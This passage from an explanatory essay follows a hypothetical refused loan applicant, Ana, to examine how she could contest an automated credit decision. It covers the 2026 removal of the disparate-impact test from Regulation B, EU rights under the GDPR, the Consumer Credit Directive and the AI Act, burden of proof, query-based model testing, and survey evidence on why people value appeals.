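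Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised the effects test, US credit law's name for the disparate impact test. Under it, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group much more than others, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. Ana could have used the test against a rule that refused anyone with less than three years in their current job, or against a lender that had ignored an equally good but less discriminatory model.

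The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, abolished the test in a rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July. Under the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a neutral criterion breaks the Act only if it is a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected characteristic. This makes a big difference for machine learning, because a model may learn by itself to mark down career breaks without anyone intending to disadvantage women.

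### Why the Bureau removed the effects test

The Bureau argues mainly from the ECOA's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that refer to the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The ECOA only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the Bureau reads as referring to a lender's reasons. The Bureau adds that the effects test originally entered Regulation B solely because of congressional committee reports, which it says can't override the text of a law.

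The Bureau also argues that the test could defeat the Act's purpose. A lender worried about unequal results might consider race or sex when designing its policies. In the Bureau's view, this raises constitutional problems and could discourage lenders from adopting new methods that would expand access to credit.

Critics dispute the Bureau's reading of the text. They point out that the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a second section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The Bureau replies that an exemption in the same section showed that Congress had such claims in mind, and that the ECOA has no similar exemption. Critics also point to the ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. They say this implies that some violations are unintentional, while the Bureau says it may refer only to different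 degrees of intent.

The history gives the critics more support. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments said that courts and agencies could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and it named the Supreme Court's leading disparate-impact case as a guide. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* adds that regulators under both parties then accepted the disparate-impact test for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without removing it. The Senate report is good evidence of what Congress believed in 1976, but the disputed wording dates from 1974. Two federal appeals courts have held that the ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those judgments on other grounds. Two more assumed the point without deciding it.

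Much of this dispute is about how to read a statute, not whether unequal effects are unfair. Many commenters on the proposal warned that intentional discrimination is hard to prove in automated lending. The Bureau answered that the Act still covers intentional proxies, and that any remaining gap is "a choice of Congress". So even if the Bureau is right about the law, Ana may still have an ethical complaint about a neutral rule.

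Four organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued to overturn the rule in May. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and that the two sides will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which may well agree with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit that two other groups filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

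Ana could still bring a disparate-impact claim under the ECOA itself, because since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. But the lender would have another defence. The Act protects lenders that follow an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down.

### What remains of the effects test

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about home loans. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its regulation on such claims, but it can't overturn the Supreme Court's decision that the statute permits them. NCLC notes that the Act also covers loans to repair or improve a home, so it would cover Ana's personal loan if she wanted the money for a new roof but not for a car.

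For most consumer loans, she would have to rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes, and reports that Maryland strengthened its fair housing law in May 2026. State protection matters more now that federal agencies are withdrawing from enforcement. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. Lenders are also challenging the states. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions.

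In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about its automated lending, without admitting wrongdoing. One of its models had used the average default rate at each applicant's college. The attorney general said that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that Earnest hadn't tested its models for such effects. She also objected to a rule that automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, and to refusal notices that gave inaccurate reasons. Earnest agreed to test its models and adopt written controls.

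The complaint about colleges rested on ethical grounds, since a college's default rate may help predict repayment and still have an unfair effect. The complaint about the notices mainly concerned accuracy. The attorney general relied on both the state's consumer protection law and lending discrimination law, so a similar case might succeed in Massachusetts even under the new Regulation B. But Earnest settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

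### What a refusal notice must contain

The new rule left the requirements for refusal notices unchanged. A lender must normally tell Ana its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If it refuses her, it must either give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually affected the decision, but the lender needn't explain how each one did. For example, it may write "length of employment" without saying that hers was too short or how long would have been enough.

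If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA also requires it to tell her the name of the bureau, any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. She can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

All this mostly helps her contest the decision on epistemic grounds. If the notice mentions a default that she doesn't recognise, she knows what to check. The notice must also state that the law prohibits discrimination, but it doesn't have to tell her what score a man would have received or how many women the lender refuses. At best it might give her a clue. If it lists "gaps in employment", for example, she may suspect that the lender is penalising mothers, but she would need other evidence to prove it.

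### Europe's data protection rights

The GDPR gives Ana three relevant rights. Under Article 16, she can have inaccurate data corrected, which is an epistemic ground much like the one in the FCRA. She can also have incomplete data completed, depending on what the organisation uses the data for. She could therefore argue for adding her new contract to the file, although the article doesn't require the lender to change its model to take the contract into account. She would probably struggle to get the score corrected, since 0.74 is an accurate record of what the model calculated.

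Article 15 entitles the applicant to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. A lender can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, for example, but it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result.

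Article 22 doesn't specify any grounds for contesting a decision. Ana could use it to argue that the model's assessment of her was wrong, that using her postcode was unfair, or that the lender skipped a promised review. But the article doesn't specify which arguments should change the lender's decision, so the lender could listen to her, disagree and refuse her again.

Two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice made these rights more useful in credit cases. In a case about SCHUFA, the court ruled in December 2023 that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which the lender "draws strongly". Before the judgment, a bureau could say it had only supplied a number, and a lender could say a member of staff had made the final decision. In Europe, Ana may therefore be able to contest a score as well as the data behind it.

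The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a woman was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the company had actually used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide what to disclose.

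The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much her result would have changed if her data had been different. Such a counterfactual explanation usually can't prove that a refusal was a mistake, so a lender could fully comply with the judgment and still leave Ana without the evidence she needs.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. One would clarify that a lender can automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would not change the right to contest.

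### A right to human review

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, gives Ana more specific rights if a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess her creditworthiness. She can ask for a clear explanation, express her view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her about the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

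These rights apply whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if the decision isn't fully automated. Muller, in slides for the European consumer organisation BEUC, therefore describes the directive as extending the scope of the GDPR. If an employee signs off every refusal, the lender may be able to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, but Ana could still ask for a review under the directive.

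Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). But a directive requires each country to achieve a result and lets it choose how (Library of Congress, *European Union*, 2023), so Ana has to rely on her own country's legislation. If her country is late in passing it, she generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private lender.

The right to a review also has no stated grounds, but other parts of the directive provide some. The lender has to use relevant and accurate information about Ana's income, expenses and other finances, and verify it appropriately. It can't use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records and ethnic origin, and it can't base its assessment only on her credit history. If the lender ignored her income, as Svea Ekonomi did, she could argue on epistemic grounds that it hadn't done the required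 assessment.

The directive doesn't help Ana dispute the 0.80 threshold. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", but the aim is to protect people from debts they can't afford. A lender may grant credit only if the borrower is likely to meet their obligations, and it has no duty to lend to everyone who passes that test. The law doesn't require the lender to take into account the harm a refusal does to Ana.

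Ana would turn to equality law for most ethical complaints. EU directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to services, including credit. Under the ban on indirect discrimination, a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This resembles disparate impact, so Europeans still have a version of the test that the CFPB removed. The Consumer Credit Directive also bans discrimination on a longer list of grounds, including age and disability, but it lets lenders offer different conditions when objective criteria justify them. A lender could use repayment statistics to defend some differences in treatment, and Ana would then have to argue about evidence as well as fairness.

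### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation if a decision based on such a system significantly affects her in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

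Article 86 provides only a right to information. Ana doesn't have to prove that the lender violated her rights before she asks, and the article doesn't entitle her to a review or a different result. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since the Consumer Credit Directive now entitles many applicants to an explanation, the article may add little for an ordinary personal loan.

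Its start date is also open to argument. Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. If those provisions start later, a lender could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then.

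### Breaking a published policy

None of these laws gives Ana a general right to make a private lender follow its own policy. *Accardi* and *Lumba* require that of public bodies. If her lender skips the review it promised, her best argument is usually that the promise was deceptive.

In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive practices by many non-bank lenders, and the CFPB has similar powers over many providers of consumer finance. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agencies don't have to prove that the lender meant to mislead. Ana can't sue under the FTC's statute, but many state consumer protection laws allow individuals to sue.

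EU law similarly prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decisions. The ban covers a company that claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it. Consumers harmed by unfair practices also have individual remedies.

Deception law covers some broken promises better than others. If the lender advertised reviews but never carried out any, the advertisement was false. If it reviewed 999 applications and missed Ana's because of a software fault, the advertisement was broadly true, and she might struggle to show that it misled people. Yet her own-norms complaint would be just as strong in both cases.

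The broken promise could also help her prove intentional discrimination under the ECOA if the lender reviewed men who scored 0.74 but automatically refused women with the same score. In the EU, lenders must now establish and document their procedures for assessing creditworthiness, so a regulator should at least be able to find out what a lender's rules were.

### Which law fits which ground

| Ana's complaint | United States | European Union |
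|---|---|---|
| **Epistemic:** her file is wrong | FCRA dispute, if the error is verifiable | GDPR correction; the Consumer Credit Directive's requirement of accurate information |
| **Epistemic:** the lender left out relevant evidence | Regulation B, for information showing that her credit history is misleading | GDPR completion of data; human review |
| **Epistemic:** the model is wrong about people like her | No specific right to dispute the estimate | GDPR right to contest; human review |
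| **Ethical:** the lender scored her by sex | ECOA | Equality law |
| **Ethical:** a neutral rule burdens women more | Fair Housing Act for home loans; some state laws; ECOA claim in dispute | Law on indirect discrimination |
| **Ethical:** the threshold ignores the harm to her | No specific right | She can raise it in a review, but no rule requires the lender to count it |
| **Own norms:** the lender skipped a promised review | Deception law; possible evidence of discrimination | Law on misleading commercial practices |

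## Who must prove what, and what does winning change?

A right to complain gets Ana a hearing, but she still has to persuade someone that the refusal should change. The ground she chooses determines what she must show and whether winning gets her the loan.

### Enough for a review, enough for a reversal

To meet the lower of Huang and Grote's two standards, Ana has to show a serious possibility of error, and the lender should then review her case. To meet the higher one, she needs enough evidence for the lender to reverse the refusal. They leave the exact levels to the law and customs of each field. For Ana, the standards might work out like this:

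| Ana's complaint | Enough for a review | Enough for a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Her file lists a namesake's default | A date of birth that doesn't match | A score above 0.80 from the corrected file |
| The lender left out her new job | The signed contract | Good reason to think that more than 80% of such applicants repay |
| The model underestimates people like her | Approval by 30 of 100 equally good models | Repayment records that put her group above 0.80 |
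| The lender scored her by sex | A score of 0.83 with only her sex changed | Agreement that sex shouldn't count, and on what should replace her score |
| A neutral rule burdens women | Refusal rates for women and men | A fairer rule that would approve her |
| The lender skipped a promised review | The policy, her score and the log | The same documents, but they win her only the review |

When Ana's file is wrong, a review can quickly lead to a reversal, because the lender can check the entry and rerun the model. Her complaint about sex can stall even if nobody disputes the 0.83, because she and the lender then disagree about a norm, and no further fact about her finances will settle that.

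The lender's financial interest offers one way to set how much doubt should trigger a review of the file. If a review costs 0.10 units and Ana's loan would be worth 0.40 with a corrected file, the review is worth its cost when the chance that the default isn't hers is more than one in four. This calculation can't set a threshold for the complaint about sex, because a loan to Ana at 0.74 loses money whatever the review finds.

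Someone also has to decide what justifies reversing a decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes Kaminski and Urban's distinction between rights that provide only a procedure and rights that also specify the grounds for a challenge. If Ana has only a procedure, the lender can set those grounds itself. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists an appeal whose reviewer has unlimited discretion as one of five ways contestation can fail.

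### Who has the evidence?

Ana knows her own circumstances, and she can show without the lender's help that a default belongs to someone else. The lender has the model, any rival models it trained and the results of every other applicant.

Ana can't make up for the missing group data by asking other applicants. If a lender refused 26% of women and 14% of men, and she compared ten women with ten men chosen at random from its applicants, there would be about a one in three chance that she'd find no more refusals among the women than among the men. Even if an auditor published the true rates, Ana would still have to connect them to her own refusal. As Stewart points out about audits generally, an applicant can't contest a personal refusal with an overall figure for disparate impact.

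Stewart also analysed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including credit, employment and housing. Among the cases that had ended, claimants with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those with no access won 1 of 11. For claimants who had access, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the success rate.

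We can't tell from these figures how much access would help Ana. Stewart acknowledges that strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and government agencies and well-funded public interest groups had access in all 85 of their completed cases. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so some cases may have counted as "access" because they were strong. Still, it is hard to see how Ana could prove a disparate impact without the lender's data.

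### Who should have to prove it?

Huang and Grote observe that developers have to show that a model is reliable in general, while the individual has to find the error in the decision about her. There is a case for this division, because the lender has already tested the model and Ana knows things about her life that the lender doesn't. If the lender had to defend every refusal in full, it would also spend more on some small loans than it could earn from them.

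*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues instead that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms. The operator has most of the evidence, and it chose to automate the decision. Some things are also very hard for an individual to prove, such as that she never opened an account.

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter in which their city said it had found an illegal holiday rental at their address and used an AI system to detect such cases. The city threatened a fine of up to €21,750. Many participants objected to having to prove their innocence, and they broadly agreed that correcting the system's mistakes wasn't their job. A few wanted compensation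 for the time a false accusation would take up.

A sensible compromise is to require Ana to give a specific reason for doubt and the lender to answer it with evidence only the lender has. Stewart similarly proposes that if a test shows an irrelevant change to an application would greatly alter the result, the organisation must justify the difference. If the organisation has lost the records or the version of the model that made the decision, the reviewer should presume the missing evidence would have counted against it.

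The compromise works well when the file is wrong or the score depends on sex. It works less well for a neutral rule, because Ana may have no reason to suspect the rule until she sees figures for other applicants. The lender or a regulator would have to publish those figures before anyone complained.

The burden of proof matters most when nobody has the evidence. Suppose Ana says that 84 in 100 people like her would repay, the lender says 74, and it has never lent to any of them. Ana loses if she has to prove her figure, but if the lender has to prove its own, it has a reason to make some trial loans and see how many are repaid.

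### Letting Ana test the model

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. Ana could resubmit her application with the default removed, then with only her sex changed, then with only her postcode changed, and compare the results. She could test her own suspicions instead of relying on the lender to give a useful explanation.

Stewart describes a more detailed version. A refused applicant would have 30 days to ask for access to the model that made the decision, and could then submit up to 50 altered applications. She would see scores and rankings but not the model's internal workings. In Stewart's example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. That would give her grounds for an appeal, but she wouldn't win automatically, because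 the employer might be able to justify the difference.

Stewart expects a standard set of tests for protected characteristics to use 10 to 15 of the 50 queries. But Ana would need 31 queries to test every combination of five yes-or-no characteristics, and 63 for six, which is more than the limit. Huang and Grote suggest that applicants could start with their most plausible suspicions or spread their queries across different kinds of feature.

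Testing helps with some complaints more than others. Ana could learn whether removing the default would get her the loan, and whether her sex changed the result. She couldn't learn whether 0.74 is the right figure for people like her, because each test would only return the model's own estimate. She also wouldn't learn how often the lender refuses women, or what result an equally good model would have given.

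### Objections to testing

Someone who can query a model often enough may be able to reconstruct it or infer private information from its answers. Limiting queries reduces this risk but makes Ana more likely to run out before she finds anything. Stewart thinks 50 queries, available only after a refusal, are too few to map a model. That seems right for one person, but a competitor could collect 50,000 answers by paying 1,000 refused applicants for their results. A lender would therefore also have to watch for pooled results.

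Applicants could also use what they learn to game the system. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already privileged would be best at this, which could deepen inequality over time. Ana might discover that having more credit cards raises her score, and open several that she doesn't need. If the extra cards don't make her more likely to repay, the lender's predictions get worse. Stewart replies that American testers have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968 despite similar worries about gaming.

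A lender could also cheat by running a version of the model that discriminates except when it is being tested. Stewart compares this to fraud in emissions testing and suggests unannounced checks by regulators and records of any difference between how the system handles tests and real applications.

Two other issues are the cost and why algorithms should face demands that people don't. No lender lets a refused applicant repeat her interview with a loan officer 50 times, changing one answer each time. Stewart argues that this is partly because it can't be done. People can be questioned about a decision under oath, which a model can't, but a model can be run on altered cases to get exact results. This difference is a fair reason to use another method with algorithms, but it doesn't show that the method is worth the cost for a small loan.

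The strongest reason to give applicants some control is that lenders might otherwise choose the explanations that suit them, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Ana's lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had paid 200 off her credit card, without mentioning that she would also have got it if she were a man. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would require the explanation that best helps her understand why the lender refused her. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough, because she can contest the role of her sex even if it wasn't the main reason.

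### Help from other people

Ana may not know what to test. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows her own habits better than anyone but doesn't know which of them matter. A doctor can help by asking the right questions. Huang and Grote suggest giving applicants case workers, an idea from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. A case worker who had seen earlier disputes about the same model could tell Ana which features had caused trouble before and help her turn a test result into an argument.

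Fieldwork on public services supports the idea that people need this kind of help. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) examined applications for land deeds and housing support near Chennai, India, and for affordable housing in the Boston area. It draws on interviews with applicants, officials, and the charity workers, case managers and lawyers who helped applicants. In the Indian communities, the application process took years. People needed clear information about decisions to contest them, but that was not enough. They also relied heavily on the continuing work of helpers and of the communities themselves.

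Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary of the same research, mentions fear of contesting and lack of legal knowledge as reasons people didn't act on an explanation. None of these services used algorithms, so the study can't show how well case workers would cope with a credit model. But fear and lack of legal knowledge would also hinder a refused borrower, and 50 free queries would not remove them.

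### What changes if Ana wins?

If Ana proves that the default isn't hers, the lender reruns her application with a corrected file, and nobody else's application is affected. If the credit bureau corrects its record, that helps her with other lenders too.

A mistake in the model is also an epistemic problem, but it requires a wider correction. If 84 in 100 people with Ana's features would repay, the lender should raise its estimate for all of them, and Ana would get her loan along with the others.

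An unfair rule should change for everyone it treats unfairly, but the change may not help the person who complained. If equal numbers of men and women have Ana's finances, removing sex from the model gives them all 0.785, and the lender refuses them all, including Ana, even though her complaint succeeded.

The lender could instead approve Ana as if she were a man, at an expected loss of 0.30 units. But every other woman with her finances has the same claim. If there are 50 such women, including Ana, the expected loss from approving them all is 15 units, twice what the lender expects to earn from the 50 men. An exception for Ana alone would cost the lender little, but the unfair rule would still apply to the other 49.

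Switching to a fairer model can also leave the person who asked for it without a loan. Suppose the lender replaces its model, which refuses 260 women and 140 men, with an equally profitable one that refuses 200 of each. If the new model refuses only women whom the old one also refused, 60 of the 260 women gain a loan and 200 are still refused. At least 60 men who would have got loans are now refused. These men had no part in Ana's dispute, which is a reason for a regulator or court to consider the change, rather than leaving it to Ana and the lender.

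If Ana wins only the review she was promised, the lender also owes a review to the other applicants it skipped, but they may never find out unless the lender checks its records for similar cases.

### Do Ana and the lender want the same thing?

An honest lender wants to find good customers it has missed. When Ana's corrected file shows a 0.88 chance of repayment, approving her is in the lender's interests as well as hers.

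But the shared aim has limits. Huang and Grote point out that an organisation may prefer to hide an error that could reduce public trust in it or expose it to legal claims. Ana wants the loan even if 0.74 is exactly right, so she has no reason to mention her rising rent.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people prefer a human reviewer to an algorithm because they think a human is easier to influence. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for a human reviewer. Some may have hoped that a human would understand them better, while others may just have wanted a better chance of winning.

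An unfair rule can put the two sides in direct conflict. In the example of the two districts, an applicant from South who wants the lender to ignore postcodes is asking it to give up half its profit. The conflict is smaller when an equally profitable and less unequal model exists. Even then, the lender may fear that admitting the problem to one woman will invite claims from all the others.

### What people want when they contest

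If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, they should value them more when a system makes more mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* with 1,919 American job seekers. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose one from each pair. The systems varied at random in who made the decision, whether they offered an appeal and other safeguards, and what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%).

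Offering human review after a rejection made participants 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a system. An independent bias audit added only 6.8 points. Putting a human in charge of the final decision added about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

An appeal affected people's choices about as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. The difference was probably less than three percentage points, even though a perfect appeal would help three times as many qualified people at the higher rate. This is evidence against the idea that people want appeals only to correct mistakes. They may also want a say, or respectful treatment. But Wang and colleagues didn't tell participants how well the appeals worked, and people may have assumed that a system with many errors would have poor appeals too. The choices were also hypothetical, and the appeals were free.

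An earlier experiment, *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023), showed 267 people a fictional loan approval process, with or without explanations, human oversight and a right to contest. People thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but there was no evidence that human oversight made a difference, whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own result differed partly because their participants knew that a human would make the decision, not just supervise it. Participants in the loan experiment could still rate the applicant's voice and influence over the outcome poorly, even when the process included an appeal. Their comments also showed a tension between wanting the lender to consider personal circumstances and wanting it to treat everyone consistently.

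Neither experiment asked people to choose between epistemic and ethical grounds. The interviews about holiday rentals come closer to comparing the two. Participants at every level of AI knowledge wanted to question whether the decision was correct and whether the city had proper proof. They also raised ethical and legal questions, including whether the policy behind the decision was appropriate and whether the city could lawfully use AI for this. Bias, discrimination and privacy came up mainly among those who knew more about AI. Only people with experience of AI fairness tended to question how the developers had built the system or weighted its features.

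The scenario probably encouraged participants to look for mistakes first, because the letter accused them of something they either had or hadn't done, whereas a lender's refusal concerns the future. All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and a few said they wouldn't have read the information about the system outside the interview. Even so, the pattern suggests that people who know little about AI may miss some ethical grounds unless someone points them out.

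Many participants wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They generally wanted to sort out their own case first, and thought a challenge to the system itself would work better if people brought it as a group. One said that if more people got the letter, those people might form a consortium to discredit the system, but that someone who was the only one among their friends to get it wouldn't immediately try.
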